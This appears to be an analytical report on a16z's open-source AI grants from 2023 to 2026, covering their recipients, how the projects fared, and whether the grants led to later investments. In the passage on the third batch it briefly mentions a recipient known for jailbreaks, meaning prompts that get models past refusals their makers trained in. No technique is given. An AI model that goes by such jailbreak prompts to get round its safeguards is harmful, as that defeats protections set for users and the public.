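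In September 2026, VandeHei and Allen reported in *Behind the Curtain* that leading AI developers admit they do not fully understand their systems. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire was more hopeful in a 26,000-word blog post that October. He argues that networks only look tangled because researchers have misread them. His example is a neuron, a single unit of a network, in an early image-recognition model. It responded to both cars and cats, which seemed unrelated, but he now thinks it detects a V shape common to both.

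Other specialists were unconvinced. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch. Nanda also disputes it, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Even if Cammarata turns out to be right, his argument does not support Andreessen's 2023 statement. Cammarata had himself long doubted that anyone would understand these networks in detail.

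## Later grants and what became of the first recipients, December 2023 to 2026

a16z has announced two more batches of grants, seven on 13 December 2023 and eight on 26 June 2025, which brings the total to 23. It seems not to have announced a fourth by December 2026. In late November a16z's infrastructure page listed new investments, essays and podcasts but no grants, though it shows only recent items.

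Neither of the later announcements gives amounts, a budget or a way to apply. When the third batch came out, the program's team asked the public to suggest future recipients, the closest a16z has come to taking applications.

### The second batch

In December 2023 Bornstein and Radovanovic wrote that the new grants would complement the fine-tuning projects of the first batch. Most of the money now went to tools for training, hosting and evaluating language models, and to visual AI. Two summaries of the announcement, *Boosting Open Source AI* and Best of AI, list the same seven recipients.

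Four of them worked on language models. Common Crawl keeps a free archive of web pages that many developers use as training text. Axolotl, by Wing Lian, is a framework for fine-tuning. SkyPilot runs jobs on several cloud services, so a developer who finds no available GPUs at one company can try another. LMSYS, a group of university researchers, had built the Vicuna chatbot and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. a16z named three LMSYS members in the grant: Lianmin Zheng, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ying Sheng.

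The other grants went to Haotian Liu's LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images; Deforum, a community that makes animations with AI; and a developer known as Lucidrains, who writes open-source code for influential models.

SkyPilot suits the original reason for the program well because it finds available GPUs, which helps everyone who trains models, while a grant for one person's fine-tuning pays only for that person's runs. Common Crawl is an odder choice because it is an established nonprofit whose archive OpenAI and other large companies have used to train closed models. The grant therefore helped those companies as well as the small developers a16z had described in August.

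### The third batch and the change of purpose

In August 2023, Bornstein and Radovanovic said the program's purpose was to "help close this resource gap". Neither later announcement mentions a gap or repeats the promise to free developers from pressure to earn money. In June 2025, Radovanovic and Bornstein described the recipients as people working outside the major labs, and said the new batch focused on understanding what frontier models (the most capable ones) can do and on "testing their boundaries".

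Five of the eight entries fit that focus. Two are benchmarks:

- SWE-bench, by John Yang, Carlos E. Jimenez and Alexander Wettig, gives a model a real software project and a problem that someone reported in it. The model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The grant also covered SWE-agent, a program that lets a model work on such problems.
- ARC Prize, represented by Greg Kamradt, uses puzzles that a model should not be able to solve from memory. In the best-known ones the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

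The other three are individuals who experiment with models. Andy Ayrey runs truth_terminal, a partly autonomous AI agent with an account on X. The person known as Janus explores what a16z calls the "philosophical and creative frontiers" of AI. Pliny is known for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer questions its maker trained it to refuse. a16z had already funded models that refuse less, but jailbreaks differ in that a company can respond to a published one by changing its own service.

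The remaining grants were similar to those made in 2023. Jaret Burkett, who works under the name Ostris, makes tools for training image generators on consumer hardware. Timothy Jaeryang Baek's Open WebUI lets people run an AI service on their own machines, even offline. SGLang, by Sheng and Zheng of LMSYS, does much the same job as vLLM.

"Outside of the major labs" is a looser test than "open source" because it concerns who does the work more than which models the work is for. A benchmark can be open to everyone and still be most useful to OpenAI or Google, which want to know how their closed models compare. Radovanovic and Bornstein nevertheless thank the recipients for ensuring that AI "remains open, innovative, and accessible to all". Open WebUI clearly helps with that, but a puzzle benchmark seems to help only by letting outsiders check the big companies' claims.

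The change may also be less deliberate than it looks. The announcements are very short, and a16z may have just described whichever projects it had picked. Independent developers were known for fine-tuning in mid-2023, but by 2025 many of the best-known outsiders were testing models instead.

### vLLM, TheBloke and oobabooga's interface

Three of the first eight projects give some idea of how much the grants helped developers continue their work, as a16z intended.

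vLLM has grown the most. Its speed comes from using the memory it saves to work on more requests at once. To produce the next token, a GPU has to read all of the model's weights, but one reading can serve every request in progress.

On a 40 GB GPU, the weights of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA take up 14 GB, which leaves 26 GB for intermediate results, at roughly half a megabyte per token. A server that reserves room for 2,048 tokens per request needs 1.07 GB for each and can handle 24 requests at once. If the requests use only 512 tokens each, vLLM needs about 0.27 GB per request and can handle 96. Each reading of the weights then yields 96 tokens instead of 24. The gain is less than fourfold, because the GPU also has to read the intermediate results.

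By January 2026 vLLM had over 2,000 contributors and was running on more than 400,000 GPUs at any given moment, according to Bornstein and colleagues, who had a reason to present it favourably because they were announcing an investment. The project's maintainers had just launched a company, Inferact, with $150 million in funding at a valuation of $800 million. SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026) reported that a16z led the round with another venture firm, Lightspeed.

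Bornstein and colleagues say that Inferact's main goal for the foreseeable future is to support the open-source project with money and developers. They call this a real challenge, because vLLM has to keep up with new kinds of model, new chips and models too big for one machine. If so, the grant had not closed the resource gap for vLLM. They also describe a16z as "small-scale supporters" of the project since 2023. That is the closest thing to a published figure for any of the grants.

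Inferact also intends to build a commercial inference engine. SiliconANGLE infers from a blog post by its co-founder Woosuk Kwon that the company will offer a paid version of vLLM that customers can use without managing servers. Kwon wrote that running a frontier model at scale takes a dedicated team today and should become as simple as starting a database. A company that sells this convenience has less reason to put it into the free version. This tension is common in open-source businesses and doesn't mean that Inferact will neglect vLLM, but vLLM's developers now have investors who expect a return. The grant was supposed to spare them that pressure, and perhaps it did for two years.

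Tom Jobbins, who quantized models as TheBloke, stopped much sooner. His newest repositories on Hugging Face date from 31 January 2024, five months after a16z announced his grant. There seems to be no reliable public account of why he stopped. He may have run out of money or time, or found other work, so his case doesn't show that the grant was too small.

The supply of quantized models had depended heavily on Jobbins, whom a16z had paid to make them. In September 2023 maddes8cht wrote that nobody else offered a complete set of quantized versions for every available model. After Jobbins stopped, the existing files stayed online and other people went on repackaging newer models, as 10a Labs's count shows.

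oobabooga's text-generation-webui is the best evidence for a16z's original aim. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source code, recorded an update on 24 March 2026, more than two and a half years after the grant, and 919 commits, or recorded sets of changes, over about a year. Users had reported 352 problems or requests in a year, and those that had been resolved took eight days on average. The program had also come to handle images and to let models call other software.

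It is still largely one developer's project, though. oobabooga made 3,733 of its 4,742 commits, or 79%, and a single contributor, presumably oobabooga, made about 93% of those in the most recent year. If oobabooga lost interest, development could stop as suddenly as Jobbins's uploads did. oobabooga still asks for donations through Patreon on the project's page, so the grant did not settle how to pay for the work. It is also impossible to tell how much of the later development the grant paid for, because oobabooga had started the project eight months earlier and might have continued anyway.

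### Whether grants led to investments

a16z later invested in companies that grew out of two projects it had given grants to, vLLM and LMSYS. A third company, RadixArk, grew out of SGLang and found its money elsewhere.

| Company | Project and date of a16z's grant | Seed round | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | LMSYS, December 2023 | $100 million, May 2025 | $600 million | a16z and UC Investments |
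| Inferact | vLLM, August 2023 | $150 million, January 2026 | $800 million | a16z and Lightspeed |
| RadixArk | SGLang, June 2025 | $100 million, May 2026 | $400 million | Accel and Spark Capital |

Inferact is the clearest case. Bornstein co-wrote both the grant and investment announcements, and the second cites the grant and the users' meeting at a16z's office as reasons the investment is "especially close to our hearts". The planned dinner that Hartford described also suggests that the firm saw recipients as possible founders from the beginning.

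a16z also supported Chatbot Arena before investing in LMArena, the company that runs it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the project had earlier relied on grants and donations from a16z, Google's Kaggle and Together Computer. Bloomberg Law's *Group Behind Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup* (2025) named a16z as a lead investor. Midha (2025), in *Investing in LMArena*, announced the deal for a16z without mentioning the grant.

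Roof and Drew reported in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that LMArena later raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, including the new money. Its existing shares were therefore worth $1.55 billion. If the $600 million seed valuation also included new money, shares from the seed round had risen about 2.6 times on paper, but a16z received none of that gain from its 2023 grant.

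SGLang shows that a grant did not secure a deal. Like vLLM, it speeds up inference, and it is especially good at avoiding repeated work. Suppose 100 users each send a chatbot a 50-token question, and the operator puts the same 1,000 tokens of instructions before each one. A server that starts afresh every time processes 105,000 input tokens, while SGLang can reuse its results for the instructions and process only 6,000. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD back $100M round for AI tooling startup RadixArk* (2026) describes this reuse. It also cites RadixArk's figure that SGLang powers clusters with more than 400,000 graphics cards in total, about as many as a16z claimed for vLLM.

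Sheng, a co-founder of RadixArk, had been named in two a16z grants, one for LMSYS and one for SGLang, but the long list of investors in RadixArk's announcement does not include a16z. a16z may have tried to invest and lost to Accel, or it may not have tried. It had backed Inferact, a direct competitor, less than four months earlier, and venture firms usually avoid funding two rivals.

Other investors had met these developers early. Sequoia Capital's *Building the Future*, which introduces the firm's open-source fellows for 2024, covers the people behind vLLM and Chatbot Arena, and Cooley's *Inferact Announces $150 Million Seed Financing* (2026) lists Sequoia among Inferact's investors. LMSYS, which became a nonprofit in September 2024 and helped SGLang develop, lists a16z as one of 19 donors. The list also includes Nvidia and AMD, which later invested in RadixArk, but not Accel and Spark Capital,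 which led RadixArk's funding round.

a16z also had other ways of finding these teams. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of Inferact, directs the Berkeley laboratory that developed vLLM. He had earlier co-founded the software company Databricks, which a16z has backed since 2013. By 2026, moreover, any investor interested in inference would have heard of vLLM. a16z might well have led the Inferact round without ever having made a grant, so the order of events proves neither that it made the grant in order to invest later nor that the grant won it the deal.

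Most of the 23 grants have no known investment by a16z after them. This is what one would expect if a16z ran the program mainly to support open-source work, but it is only weak evidence against the idea that the firm was scouting for startups, because scouting of this kind is cheap. If each grant had been $50,000, an assumed figure, all 23 would have cost $1.15 million, less than 1% of what Inferact raised in a single round. A firm could fund 20 projects that never become companies and still make far more than it spent if the grants helped it into one good deal.
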